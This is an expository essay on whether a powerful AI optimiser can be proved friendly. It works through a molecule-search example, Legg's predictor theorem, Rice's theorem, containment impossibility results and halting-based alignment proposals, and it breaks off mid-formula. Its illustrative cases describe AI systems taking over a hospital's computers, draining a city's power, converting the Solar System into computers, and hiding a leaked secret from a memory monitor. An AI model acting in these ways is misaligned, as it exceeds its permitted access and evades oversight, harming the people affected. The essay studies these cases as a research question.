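# Proving that a powerful optimiser is friendly: the case of a hard but finite problem

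## What a proof of friendliness would have to say

Provable friendliness is the idea that people could prove mathematically, before they switch on a powerful AI system, that it will benefit humanity and not harm it. This use of "friendly" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly AI" for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

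An optimiser searches among possible actions or answers for those that score highest on some goal, as a chess program does with moves. The term does not imply a mind. Yudkowsky (2006), in a book chapter on AI as a global risk, counted natural selection as an optimisation process. It is hard to prove theorems about the whole future of a powerful optimiser, so it helps to start with a smaller case. Suppose people give the optimiser a single hard but finite task whose solution would help humanity. Could a proof completed beforehand guarantee that the optimiser succeeds and does no harm?

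In the 2000s, Yudkowsky hoped, out of caution, for an AI whose friendliness someone could prove. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 essay, he wrote that his younger self should have refused to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe". According to Hibbard's *Open Source AI*, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in a September 2006 blog post, "Unprovability of Friendly AI", that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions stay friendly. Later papers still disagreed about whether to seek a proof. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, concluded that friendliness cannot be guaranteed and that developers should try to make it more likely instead. But Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*,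 argued that the only way to guarantee control over AI is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements.

### A search too large to finish

Suppose a laboratory wants a treatment for some disease. It has narrowed the search to molecules that chemists can describe by 300 yes-or-no choices, such as whether a certain side group sits at a certain position, which gives $2^{300}$ candidates. The laboratory has also written a program that takes the description of one molecule, always finishes, and returns "pass" or "fail". Passing might mean that the molecule, by calculation, binds strongly to one protein and weakly to a list of others. The system must name one molecule that passes, within a fixed time limit.

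In principle, a very simple program could do this by testing the candidates in order and stopping at the first one that passes. But there are $2^{300}$ candidates, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A machine that completed $10^{18}$ tests a second would need about $2 \times 10^{72}$ seconds, or some $6 \times 10^{64}$ years, to test them all. The universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old. A machine a billion times faster would still need more than $10^{55}$ years.

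The large number of candidates makes the problem hard only if passing molecules are rare enough. If one in a million passed, random guessing would find one almost at once. But there can still be many passing molecules. If $10^{60}$ of the candidates passed, random guessing would need about $2 \times 10^{30}$ tries on average, or roughly 65,000 years at the same speed.

A problem is "hard but finite" here if it has finitely many candidate answers and a fixed time limit, but too many candidates to try one by one. An optimiser is useful for such a problem because it can exploit regularities in the chemistry and look at only a tiny fraction of the candidates. This also makes it difficult to reason about. It is easy to see why a program that tries every candidate is correct. If a program skips almost all of them, there must be a reason why the skipping is safe, and that reason may be complicated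 or may not exist.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In everyday mathematics, a proof is an argument that convinces experts. The friendliness proof has to meet a stricter standard, because a mistake could do serious harm and the people relying on the proof may not be able to follow every line. It should be written in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules that lets a computer check every step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof in such a system is a finite sequence of formulas that can be checked without insight.

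A specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do. For a chip that multiplies, the specification is that for every pair of input numbers up to some size, the output is their product. Formal verification means proving, in a formal system, that a program or chip meets its specification.

Two results from the 1930s limit proofs of this kind. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (the symbols are logicians' labels for "every case" and "some case" statements), stress an asymmetry in this result: if a program stops, its run is finite evidence that it does, but no stretch of a run, however long, shows that a program will never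 stop.

In his first incompleteness theorem, of 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. A system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. According to the encyclopedia entry, the theorem is always relative to one formal system, and a statement that one system leaves open is provable in another, if only because the other adopts it as an axiom. The theorem therefore does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, although people often take it to mean this.

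Despite these results, engineers do prove interesting things about software. As Yudkowsky noted, no method can predict whether an arbitrary computational system multiplies, yet chips that multiply reliably exist because engineers choose designs they understand. Much of the dispute is about whether engineers can still choose such designs when the system is a powerful optimiser.

### The form of the theorem

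Suppose the laboratory hires a logician to write down what it wants proved. The sentence would look like this: for every environment that world model $W$ allows, system $S$, run for at most $T$ steps, satisfies specification $\varphi$. In symbols, with $E$ for a single environment and $\models$ for "satisfies":

$$\text{for every } E \in W: \quad \mathrm{run}(S, E, T) \models \varphi$$

Where chance plays a part, either inside the system or outside it, the laboratory may have to settle for a version that allows a small probability of failure, $\varepsilon$:

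$$\text{for every } E \in W: \quad \Pr[\,\mathrm{run}(S, E, T) \models \varphi\,] \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the specification fails in at most one run in a billion. Both versions follow the scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, includes both kinds of guarantee, absolute and probabilistic, and allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system.

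Most of the difficulty is in what the letters stand for. An environment $E$ is one complete way the surroundings could behave while $S$ runs, including which inputs arrive, whether the power stays on, and what people do with the messages they receive. $W$ is the set of environments that the proof covers. If $W$ contains no power cuts, the theorem guarantees nothing during a power cut. A larger $W$ makes the theorem stronger and usually harder to prove. If the world model is contradictory, $W$ is empty, and every theorem of this form is true but worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification, and to err where feasible on the side of including too much.

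The words "for every" separate such a theorem from a record of successful tests. Kang and Kim explain that one bad case is enough to refute a claim about all cases, but good cases do not establish it unless they are all the cases. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI's testers evaluated in detail over several months. Users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

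However, proving the theorem doesn't require predicting which molecule $S$ will choose or how it will reach that choice. Yudkowsky compares this to the work of civil engineers, who can show that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons without calculating the exact load that would break it. A specification can set a minimum in the same way. The engineers also choose which bridge to build, and they can include a safety margin.

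### Success, aim and harm

So far $\varphi$ could be anything. In arguments about friendly AI people tend to put one of three quite different statements in its place, sometimes without noticing that they have switched. For the molecule search the three look like this:

- **Success claim.** At some step no later than $T$, $S$ outputs a molecule for which the test returns "pass".
- **Aim claim.** At every step, $S$ takes whichever option scores highest, by its own estimates, on the goal of finding a molecule that passes.
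- **Harm claim.** Within $T$ steps $S$ does nothing on a list of forbidden actions, such as using computers outside the laboratory, and the molecule it outputs has none of a list of forbidden properties, such as being poisonous at the intended dose.

The success claim should begin "if a passing molecule exists", because no system can succeed if none of the $2^{300}$ molecules passes. The harm claim should list the kinds of damage it covers, because "causes no damage" is not yet a mathematical statement, and a proof can rule out only the kinds of damage that someone has specified.

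None of the three claims implies another. With three claims there are six implications to break, and each one breaks easily:

| Claim that holds | Claim that fails | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | Aim | The system looks for the molecule that is cheapest to make, and the cheapest one happens to pass. |
| Success | Harm | The system finds a passing molecule after taking over a hospital's computers to speed up its search. |
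| Aim | Success | The system looks for a passing molecule throughout, and time runs out. |
| Aim | Harm | The system pursues the goal faithfully and uses up a city's electricity in doing so. |
| Harm | Success | The system stops at once and outputs nothing. |
| Harm | Aim | The system looks for the heaviest molecule, on a sealed computer, and the chemists discard its answer. |

The case with the longest history is an AI that faithfully pursues its assigned aim and causes harm. Yudkowsky described a sceptic's scenario in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the AI turns the whole Solar System into computing machinery, killing everyone in the process. He replied that the story shocks us only because we all recognise the behaviour as unfriendly, so humans have the judgement that the AI lacks, and an AI that fully understood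 that judgement might need no design compromises. That may be right as a hope for design, but it is less help in writing $\varphi$, because sharing a judgement does not give us a formula for it.

Harm can also come from outside the AI. Goertzel (2010), in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*, distinguishes an AI that is friendly internally, in its own reasoning, from one that is friendly physically, in its effects. His extreme example is a race of aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1000. Even an AI with perfect aims would then doom the Earth by existing. One can exclude such aliens from $W$, and Goertzel thinks this is probably sensible, provided that the assumption is stated explicitly. If the aliens did arrive, the harm claim would fail, but the aim claim would still hold because it concerns only the reasoning inside the computer.

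A laboratory would presumably want all three claims, and it can prove them separately and combine the results. In the probabilistic version, if the claims fail with probability at most $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$, then all three hold together with probability at least $1 - (\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3)$, whether or not the failures are related. But some of the claims require much more of the prover than others. The obstacles that Goertzel and Pitt raise to provable friendliness include the need for a formal definition of the goal and the likely need for a formal description of the physical environment. A harm claim that covers effects on people faces both obstacles, while an aim claim about a molecule test largely avoids them, because the goal is already a program and the reasoning happens inside a chip.

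### Who does the proving

"Provably friendly" is also ambiguous about who or what does the proving. People can prove something about the system before they switch it on, or the system itself can prove something about its next action or about a successor it is about to build. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an example of the second kind. Before each step, it tries to prove that the step will help it achieve its goal. Goertzel discusses this theoretical design and thinks it unlikely ever to be practical.

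The distinction matters when a system can rewrite its own program. If $S$ is a fixed search program, a proof that people finish beforehand covers the entire run. If $S$ may write a better search program partway through and hand the work over to it, people could prove a theorem that already covers every program $S$ might write, which is hard. Or they could let $S$ change itself only when it has a proof that the new version still meets $\varphi$. They would then have to establish beforehand that $S$ accepts only valid proofs and never changes itself without one. Either way, people must do some of the proving unless they are willing to trust the system without proof.

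People don't have to find the proof themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to do much of the work of formal verification, which isn't circular as long as the checking stays separate. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof on its steps alone, so, as Kang and Kim observe, it makes no difference how the proof was produced. The laboratory could even let an untrusted AI write the proof about $S$, but it would have to trust the checker and its own choice of $W$ and $\varphi$.

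## The argument that success cannot be proved for powerful systems

The laboratory may be asking for a proof that does not exist, however good its logicians are. Shane Legg argued for a similar conclusion in his 2006 blog post. The reconstruction below relies on later summaries of the post and on the passages that Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks nobody can fully control advanced AI.

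### Legg's argument and its fate

The argument starts from the premise that friendliness includes benefiting people, so a friendly AI has to succeed at something hard that people need done, such as finding the laboratory's molecule. A proof that the AI is friendly must therefore also prove that it will succeed. But the argument claims that Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to proving success for very powerful systems. The AI may succeed even though the formal system contains no proof that it will.

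Friendliness is the conjunction of the success claim and the harm claim. A formal system that proves a conjunction also proves each part, so if it can't prove the success claim, it can't prove friendliness, however easy the harm claim is to prove. Yudkowsky's reply about intentions amounts to leaving the success claim out.

Legg's attempt to turn the argument into a proof did not hold up. In 2016 the blog Nintil reported that Legg had once thought he had a sketch of a proof, but that it "wasn't solid". A commenter there, jsevillamol, also called the outline wrong. Neither names the faulty step. Legg came to treat the question as open. In a copy of the post archived in 2008, which Yampolskiy quotes, Legg wrote that it is hard to define "friendly", hard to prove an AI friendly, and also hard to prove that nobody can. He still suspected "that proving the friendliness of arbitrarily powerful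 AIs is impossible". His intuition was that people can most likely prove nothing of interest about an extremely complex system.

In the same year Legg proved a theorem of this sort, but about prediction rather than friendliness. Nintil points out that this theorem, which also appears in Legg's doctoral thesis, is independent of the sketch on the blog. The sketch's failure therefore doesn't count against the theorem.

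### Predictors for every simple sequence

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that guess the next symbol of an endless sequence of zeros and ones. A predictor, in his sense, is a program that accepts any finite string of bits, always finishes, and returns one bit as its guess for what comes next. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. It learns to predict a sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some position $r$ onwards every guess is right:

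$$\text{for some } r \text{ and all } k \geq r: \quad p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_k) = x_{k+1}$$

Nobody has to know what $r$ is. It only has to exist.

Legg grades sequences by difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K(\omega)$ of a sequence $\omega$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 010101… has a very low complexity because a very short program generates it. A sequence of a million coin tosses followed by zeros forever almost certainly has a complexity of around a million, since there is usually no shorter way to produce the tosses than to list them. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

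Let $C_n$ be the set of all computable sequences with complexity at most $n$, and let $P_n$ be the set of predictors that learn to predict every sequence in $C_n$. For large $n$, a member of $P_n$ is a very capable program, because it eventually predicts correctly any sequence that a program of up to $n$ bits can produce.

Such predictors exist, and Legg shows how to build one. The predictor is given the number $h$ of programs with at most $n$ bits that print symbols forever. To guess symbol $k+1$, it runs all the programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ symbols each. It keeps those whose first $k$ symbols match the sequence so far, and copies the next symbol from one of them, using a fixed rule to break ties. For large enough $k$, only the $h$ endless programs print that many symbols, and any that generate a different sequence already differ from the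 correct one within the first $k$ symbols, so every guess from then on is right. Since $h$ is smaller than $2^{n+1}$, it fits into $n+1$ bits, and the whole predictor needs only slightly more than $n$ bits.

Could a much shorter program do the same job? Legg proves that it could not. Take any predictor $p$ and construct a sequence that defeats it, by choosing at each position the opposite of what $p$ guesses. If $p$ guesses 0 at the start and afterwards always repeats the last symbol, the defeating sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and $p$ gets every symbol wrong. A program for this sequence needs only $p$ itself and a few instructions that run $p$ and flip its answer. So the defeating sequence is at most a constant $c$ more complex than $p$. If $p$ belongs to $P_n$, it fails on no sequence in $C_n$, so the defeating sequence must have a complexity above $n$. Hence

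$$p \in P_n \quad \Rightarrow \quad K(p) > n - c$$

where $K(p)$ is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as $p$.

The program has to be complex here because the task is broad. A predictor that always guesses 0 is about as simple as a program can be. It learns the sequence of a million coin tosses followed by zeros after at most a million mistakes, but it learns almost nothing else.

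### Why the proofs run out

Legg's main theorem says that for any consistent formal system $F$ that can express statements of the form "$p$ is in $P_n$", there is a number $m$ such that $F$ proves no true statement of this form for any $n$ above $m$. For each $n$ there are infinitely many true statements of this form, because one can always add useless instructions to a working predictor.

The proof follows one that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin gave for Gödel's theorem. It uses a program $s$ that goes through all the proofs in $F$ one after another, which is possible because a computer can check each step. The program stops at the first proof that ends in "$p$ is in $P_n$" for some $p$, and prints that $p$. It must contain a description of $F$, the search instructions and the number $n$. Only the part that stores $n$ grows with $n$, and it grows very slowly. In Legg's coding, 1,000 takes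 about 18 bits and 1,000,000 about 30.

Suppose the fixed parts take 900 bits. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ the search program is then about 930 bits long. If it found a proof, it would print a predictor with a complexity of at most about 930, because the program would itself be a description of that predictor. But every member of $P_{1{,}000{,}000}$ has a complexity of nearly a million. So the search never finds a proof, which means that $F$ contains no such proof.

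As printed, the argument has a reversed inequality sign and a small gap. Legg goes from "$F$ proves that $p$ is in $P_n$" to "$p$ is in $P_n$", but a consistent system can still prove false statements. Assuming that $F$ proves only true statements of this form would close the gap. So would requiring $F$ to be strong enough to carry out the complexity argument above. In the second case, if the search found a $p$, $F$ would prove both that $K(p)$ is large and that $K(p)$ is small, which is impossible if $F$ is consistent.

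Legg estimates that $m$ would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes long, about one long line of text, so the limit applies well before tasks become astronomically complex.

The predictor built from $h$ suggests what is missing. For each $n$, a mathematician can write a finite list of programs, one for each possible value of $h$, and prove that at least one of them belongs to $P_n$. For $n$ above $m$, however, $F$ doesn't prove that any particular program on the list belongs to $P_n$. A stronger formal system with the correct value of $h$ as an axiom would prove this for one of them. But it is hard to see how anyone could justify accepting that axiom without knowing which of some $2^{1000}$ programs run forever.

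Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. He extends this conclusion to reinforcement learners, which learn to choose actions that bring rewards. They have to predict which actions will bring rewards, so the limits on prediction apply to them too.

### From prediction to friendliness

If "powerful" means belonging to $P_n$ for some $n$ above $m$, the argument from the blog post holds. $F$ cannot prove "$p$ is in $P_n$ and $p$ is harmless", because it would then also prove that $p$ is in $P_n$, which the theorem rules out. This combination of the theorem and the blog argument is a reconstruction that Legg did not publish. Whether it should worry the laboratory depends on how closely membership of $P_n$ resembles the job the laboratory wants done.

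The resemblance is poor, because membership of $P_n$ depends only on what happens in the long run. A predictor that guesses wrongly for the first $10^{100}$ symbols of every sequence in $C_n$ still belongs to $P_n$ if it guesses correctly ever after. The laboratory would much prefer a predictor that guesses correctly for the first $10^{100}$ symbols and wrongly ever after, because the laboratory's time limit $T$ will expire long before symbol $10^{100}$, but that predictor does not belong to $P_n$. The success claim for the molecule search is about what happens within $T$ steps, so a theorem about endless sequences doesn't apply to it.

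Legg also considered a different kind of time limit, on how long it takes to compute the sequence, and found that it removes the difficulty. Suppose that some program prints the first $n$ symbols of a sequence in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. This includes any sequence that people could compute in practice. One short predictor learns all such sequences. After $n$ symbols, it runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, discards those that don't match the symbols so far, and predicts the next symbol using the first remaining program in a fixed order. Legg proves that this works, so his paper also contains a proof of success for an enormous class of tasks.

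The predictor is useless in practice, because a single guess after 100 symbols could take about $6 \times 10^{60}$ steps. Legg suggests that it might be reasonable to restrict the resources of both the predictor and the program that generates the sequence, and to ask how quickly the predictor learns, but he says this would be much harder to analyse. His theorem therefore does not settle the case that matters most for the laboratory, a fast solver for a task with a time limit.

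The theorem also covers a whole class of tasks, while the laboratory has only one. Any single computable sequence has a predictor hardly more complex than the sequence itself. The predictor runs the program that generates the sequence and outputs the next symbol. Someone who has that program, and a proof that it never stalls, can prove in a few lines that the predictor succeeds. Legg does show that for every $n$ there is a sequence that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. But his argument for unprovability fails for a single such sequence, because the search program $s$ would have to contain a description of the sequence. That would make $s$ about as long as the predictor it was looking for, and there would be no contradiction.

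This doesn't make a proof about one task easy to find. A laboratory that already had the program behind the answers would not need an optimiser. But the obstacle is only that nobody has found a proof, and Legg's theorem gives no reason to think that none exists. A company that wanted to prove that its AI can eventually master any task up to some high complexity would be in a worse position, because that is close to what the theorem rules out.

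### Harmlessness without proof of success

Legg's proof also doesn't carry over to the harm claim alone, because it depends on every member of $P_n$ being complex, and harmless programs can be very simple. If the search program $s$ looked for a proof of "$p$ is harmless", it could stop almost at once and print a program that does nothing, which wouldn't contradict any theorem. The incompleteness argument threatens proofs that a program is both harmless and has great general power, but only because of the power.

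Complexity alone does not defeat proof, contrary to Legg's broader intuition that extreme complexity defeats almost any proof. For example, a program could store the results of a million coin tosses in a table and, for any number from one to a million, print the corresponding entry. Its complexity is almost certainly close to a million bits, yet it is trivial to prove that it always finishes and prints a single bit. An optimiser's parts, unlike the entries in a table, may interact in ways that make interesting properties very hard to prove. This is a reasonable worry about a particular design, but it doesn't follow from Kolmogorov complexity.

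In a comment on Nintil, jsevillamol replies more constructively that researchers could try to prove "if this AI is powerful, then it is safe" instead of "this AI is powerful and safe". A formal system can prove "if A, then B" even when it cannot prove A. Cryptographers similarly prove that a code is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard, although nobody has proved that the problem is hard.

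The comment's example is research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers let programs play it with access to each other's source code. They gave one type of player the impossible ability to find out whether any program halts, and proved that such a player cooperates with an equivalent copy of itself. The proof assumes this ability, so nobody has to show that a real machine could have it. Nintil answered that there is still a big gap between simple agents in such games and a fully general AI. That seems right, but it is a reason to think a proof would be difficult, and Legg's argument was supposed to show that one is impossible.

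A conditional theorem gives no assurance when its premise fails. Suppose the laboratory proves that if $S$ always finds the plan with the highest score, then $S$ harms nobody. The theorem does not cover an $S$ that finds the best plan only most of the time, and real systems are likely to be of that sort. If no system could ever meet the premise, the theorem would be true but worthless, like a theorem about an empty world model.

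A harm claim with no premise about capability avoids this problem. For example, the laboratory might prove that $S$ uses only one particular computer and outputs at most 300 bits, whatever it computes and however well or badly it works. The laboratory would still have to run $S$ to learn whether it will find a molecule. The proof also wouldn't show that the molecule is safe to take, because 300 bits are enough to describe a poison.

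### A limit on systems that people trust

Legg starts from a powerful predictor and concludes that nobody can prove how powerful it is. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) argue in the other direction in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They start from a system that people rightly trust and prove that those people can solve some problems that the system cannot.

The theorem is that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence all at once, under the following definitions. The system receives a problem and either answers it or says "don't know". It is safe if it never gives a false answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, whether because of a proof, tests, or both. It is an artificial general intelligence if it has some chance above zero of solving every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

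The proof adapts the arguments of Gödel and Turing. Let $A$ be a system that judges whether programs always finish, and let $G$ be a program that runs $A$ on $G$'s own code. If $A$ answers that $G$ always finishes, $G$ loops forever. If $A$ gives any other response, $G$ stops at once. A safe $A$ cannot answer that $G$ always finishes, because $G$ would then loop, or that $G$ fails to finish, because $G$ would then stop. It must therefore abstain, which makes $G$ stop. Assuming that $A$ is safe, we can thus prove that $G$ always finishes, but $A$ can never give that answer.

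This simple version assumes that $A$ always finishes and makes no random choices. In the full proof, $G$ receives a record of a computation by $A$ and checks it step by step instead of running $A$, so the proof needs neither assumption. Teaching $A$ the answer about $G$ does not help, because this produces a new system, $A'$, and a new program defeats $A'$ in the same way.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, which is closer to the laboratory's situation. For any number of steps $T$, there is a program with a short proof that it does not finish within $T$ steps, but $A$ must output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly $T$ steps. The program stops as soon as $A$ predicts that it won't finish in time, so a quick prediction would make it finish in time and $A$ would be wrong. If $T$ is $10^{18}$, $A$ needs almost $10^{18}$ steps to establish something that a person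 can prove in a paragraph. The same holds for some questions about whether a path connects two points in a finite network, a simple kind of search problem.

The result extends from judging whether a program finishes to judging whether it ever enters a state on a list of harmful ones, provided that $A$ always finishes and never enters such a state itself. It also holds under a weaker standard of safety. If $A$ always finishes and states probabilities that are correct to within 0.25, there is still a program that provably finishes with probability at least 0.99 and on which $A$ always abstains.

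These definitions leave out most of what people mean by a safe AI. A system counts as safe if it answers "don't know" to everything, or if it gives only true answers while taking over a hospital's computers. The version Panigrahy and Sharan published in 2026, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, uses terms that fit the theorem better, replacing "safe" with "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning".

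The standard for general intelligence is so high that a system fails it if there is even one contrived program it cannot judge, even if it solves every problem anyone cares about. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also don't claim that safety is unprovable. Their theorem assumes that people trust the system, and a proof of safety is one thing that could give them that trust.

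The theorem has little bearing on the molecule search, because the troublesome cases all involve a program that calls the system meant to judge it, and the laboratory's test program never calls $S$. Such cases could arise if $S$ had to judge programs that contain $S$, such as a successor it proposes to build. Panigrahy and Sharan think such calls may not be implausible for systems with general abilities.

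Self-modification is also central to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), which proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the system's next change to itself. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result on halting to other questions about what programs compute. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervising AI wouldn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be general too and would need a supervisor of its own.

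But these results are about a single method that works for all systems. Gumbau Mezquita grants that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, although in the worst case the computation is too long to carry out. The laboratory has only one system to verify. If it runs $S$ as a fixed program that cannot rewrite itself, it doesn't need a method that also works for other systems or for later versions of $S$.

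## What finiteness does to the undecidability results

Gumbau Mezquita's result about self-modification rests on Rice's theorem, as do many other claims that nobody can check whether an AI is safe. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about what programs compute, meaning which output, if any, they return for each input. A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that compute the same thing either both have it or both lack it. Returning a prime number for every even input is a semantic property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not, because a longer program can compute the same thing. Rice proved that every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable.

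The standard proof, which Gumbau Mezquita reproduces, turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let $q$ be a program that has the property. For any program $M$ and input $w$, we can write a program $N$ that first runs $M$ on $w$ and then, if $M$ stops, runs $q$ on $N$'s own input. If $M$ stops, $N$ computes the same thing as $q$ and so has the property. If $M$ runs forever, $N$ never returns anything and so lacks the property. A checker that could decide whether $N$ has the property would therefore also decide whether $M$ stops on $w$. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case, so no such checker exists.

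### A program that does harm only if another one stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same construction to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They model a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that receives the state of the world as input $D$ and acts on the world through its output. They ask for an algorithm, Harm($R$, $D$), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans. They assume, for the sake of argument, that people have already written a perfectly reliable set of control rules in a programming language.

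Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm. Given any program $T$ and input $I$, it runs $T$ on $I$ and then executes a routine that harms humans. $T$ cannot hurt anyone while it runs, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when $T$ stops on $I$, so an algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is also uncomputable, since they define it as blocking a program if it would harm humans and letting it run otherwise.

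The proof is sound, but this definition of containment is very demanding. A controller that may also block harmless programs is easy to write, since it could block everything. A more useful one would let a program run only if somebody supplies a proof that it is harmless, which a proof checker can verify in finite time. This controller would block HaltHarm whenever nobody could prove that $T$ runs forever. Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI under such a rule could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That is a real drawback for a system that has to act all the time in unforeseen situations. But the laboratory wants to run one program once, so it doesn't matter how many other harmless programs the controller would block.

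Alfonseca and colleagues mention that formal verification is used in train scheduling, but they think it is no help with superintelligence because it works only for very restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input. Their point about inputs is serious and applies to any harm claim that covers effects on people. Their point about languages is weaker, because every general programming language lets people write programs that are easy to analyse as well as programs that nobody can analyse, and the laboratory can choose which kind it writes.

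### One program instead of all programs

Strictly speaking, a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable. If the question is whether one particular program will harm people on one particular input, then either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, though we may not know which. So the theorems of Rice and of Alfonseca and colleagues, like the one about self-modification, concern a different problem, that of finding one method that works for all programs.

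Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, base their proposal on this difference. They call an AI aligned if a given judge program would approve its output for every input, and they accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They therefore propose that designers start from a finite set of components proved to have the desired property, and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it has the property. For example, one layer of a neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes, so a stack of finitely many layers always finishes too.

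Operations that preserve safety are much harder to find than operations that preserve finishing. Two programs that are each safe may be dangerous together, as two harmless drugs can be. Melo and colleagues give one construction that works for any model that always finishes. A filter passes each output to the judge, and if the judge rejects it, the filter replaces it with a fixed output that the judge is certain to approve. The combined system is aligned by construction, however little anyone understands about the model inside. As they point out, the judge is still difficult to write, and the replacement outputs may make the system less useful. The filter also does not prevent side effects while the model is computing.

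### Properties that Rice's theorem does not cover

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox raises a different objection to the use of Rice's theorem. He observes that people care about how a machine works as well as what it computes. Fox calls any set of machines a trait, and Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, which depend solely on what a machine computes. "Finishes within a time limit" is not semantic, because one can slow a program down without changing its outputs. Fox proves that no trait that limits time, memory or a similar resource is semantic, provided that at least one machine has the trait.

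Fox suspects that many traits people want belong to this group. An automated bus that has one second to avoid a crash but deliberates for an hour is not behaving morally, even if its eventual decision is admirable. A machine can also leak a secret without outputting it, by writing it in working memory and then erasing it while someone is watching the memory. If containment rules out such leaks, it isn't a semantic property. Fox concludes that the decidability of containment remains an open question, but accepts the result of Alfonseca and colleagues if harm depends only on inputs and outputs.

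This removes one argument for undecidability without showing that anything is decidable. Fox proves that some traits outside Rice's theorem are still undecidable. A simple example is "always finishes and has an even number of instructions". A method for deciding this would also decide whether an arbitrary program always finishes, after adding a useless instruction if the number was odd. HaltHarm doesn't depend on Rice's theorem either. It needs only the assumption that $T$ does no harm while it runs. That assumption is questionable under Fox's definition of containment, because $T$ might write a secret in its memory, but it looks reasonable for most other kinds of harm.

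A time limit helps more directly if it is a fixed number of steps. The trait "finishes within $T$ steps on every input" is decidable, even though "finishes on every input" is not. There are infinitely many inputs, but a machine that reads one symbol per step can read no more than about the first $T$ symbols of any of them. One can therefore run the machine on each of the finitely many possible beginnings of that length and check whether it stops in time.

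### Running the program to the end

The same reasoning covers any property that one can check on a finished run. Melo and colleagues note that if a model always finishes and its inputs are all $L$ bits long, one can run it on all $2^L$ possible inputs and apply the judge to every output, so alignment becomes "decidable, though intractable". According to *Free Agency and Determinism*, the physicist Seth Lloyd similarly observed that one program can predict the answers of every decision-maker that has a time limit, although no program can do this for all those without one.

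Melo and colleagues stress that halting makes it possible to determine whether a system is aligned, and that the answer may be no. They also show how easily a designer can lose the guarantee of halting. The software around a language model stops it after a fixed number of steps, but if another program calls the model repeatedly and acts on its replies until some goal is reached, the whole agent may run forever. They recommend counting steps across the entire system and setting a tractable limit, such as $2^{80}$ steps rather than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. The system should also have few enough final states, perhaps $2^5$, for human specialists to examine each one.

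They also propose to make the system itself prefer to stop, through a score of the form

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

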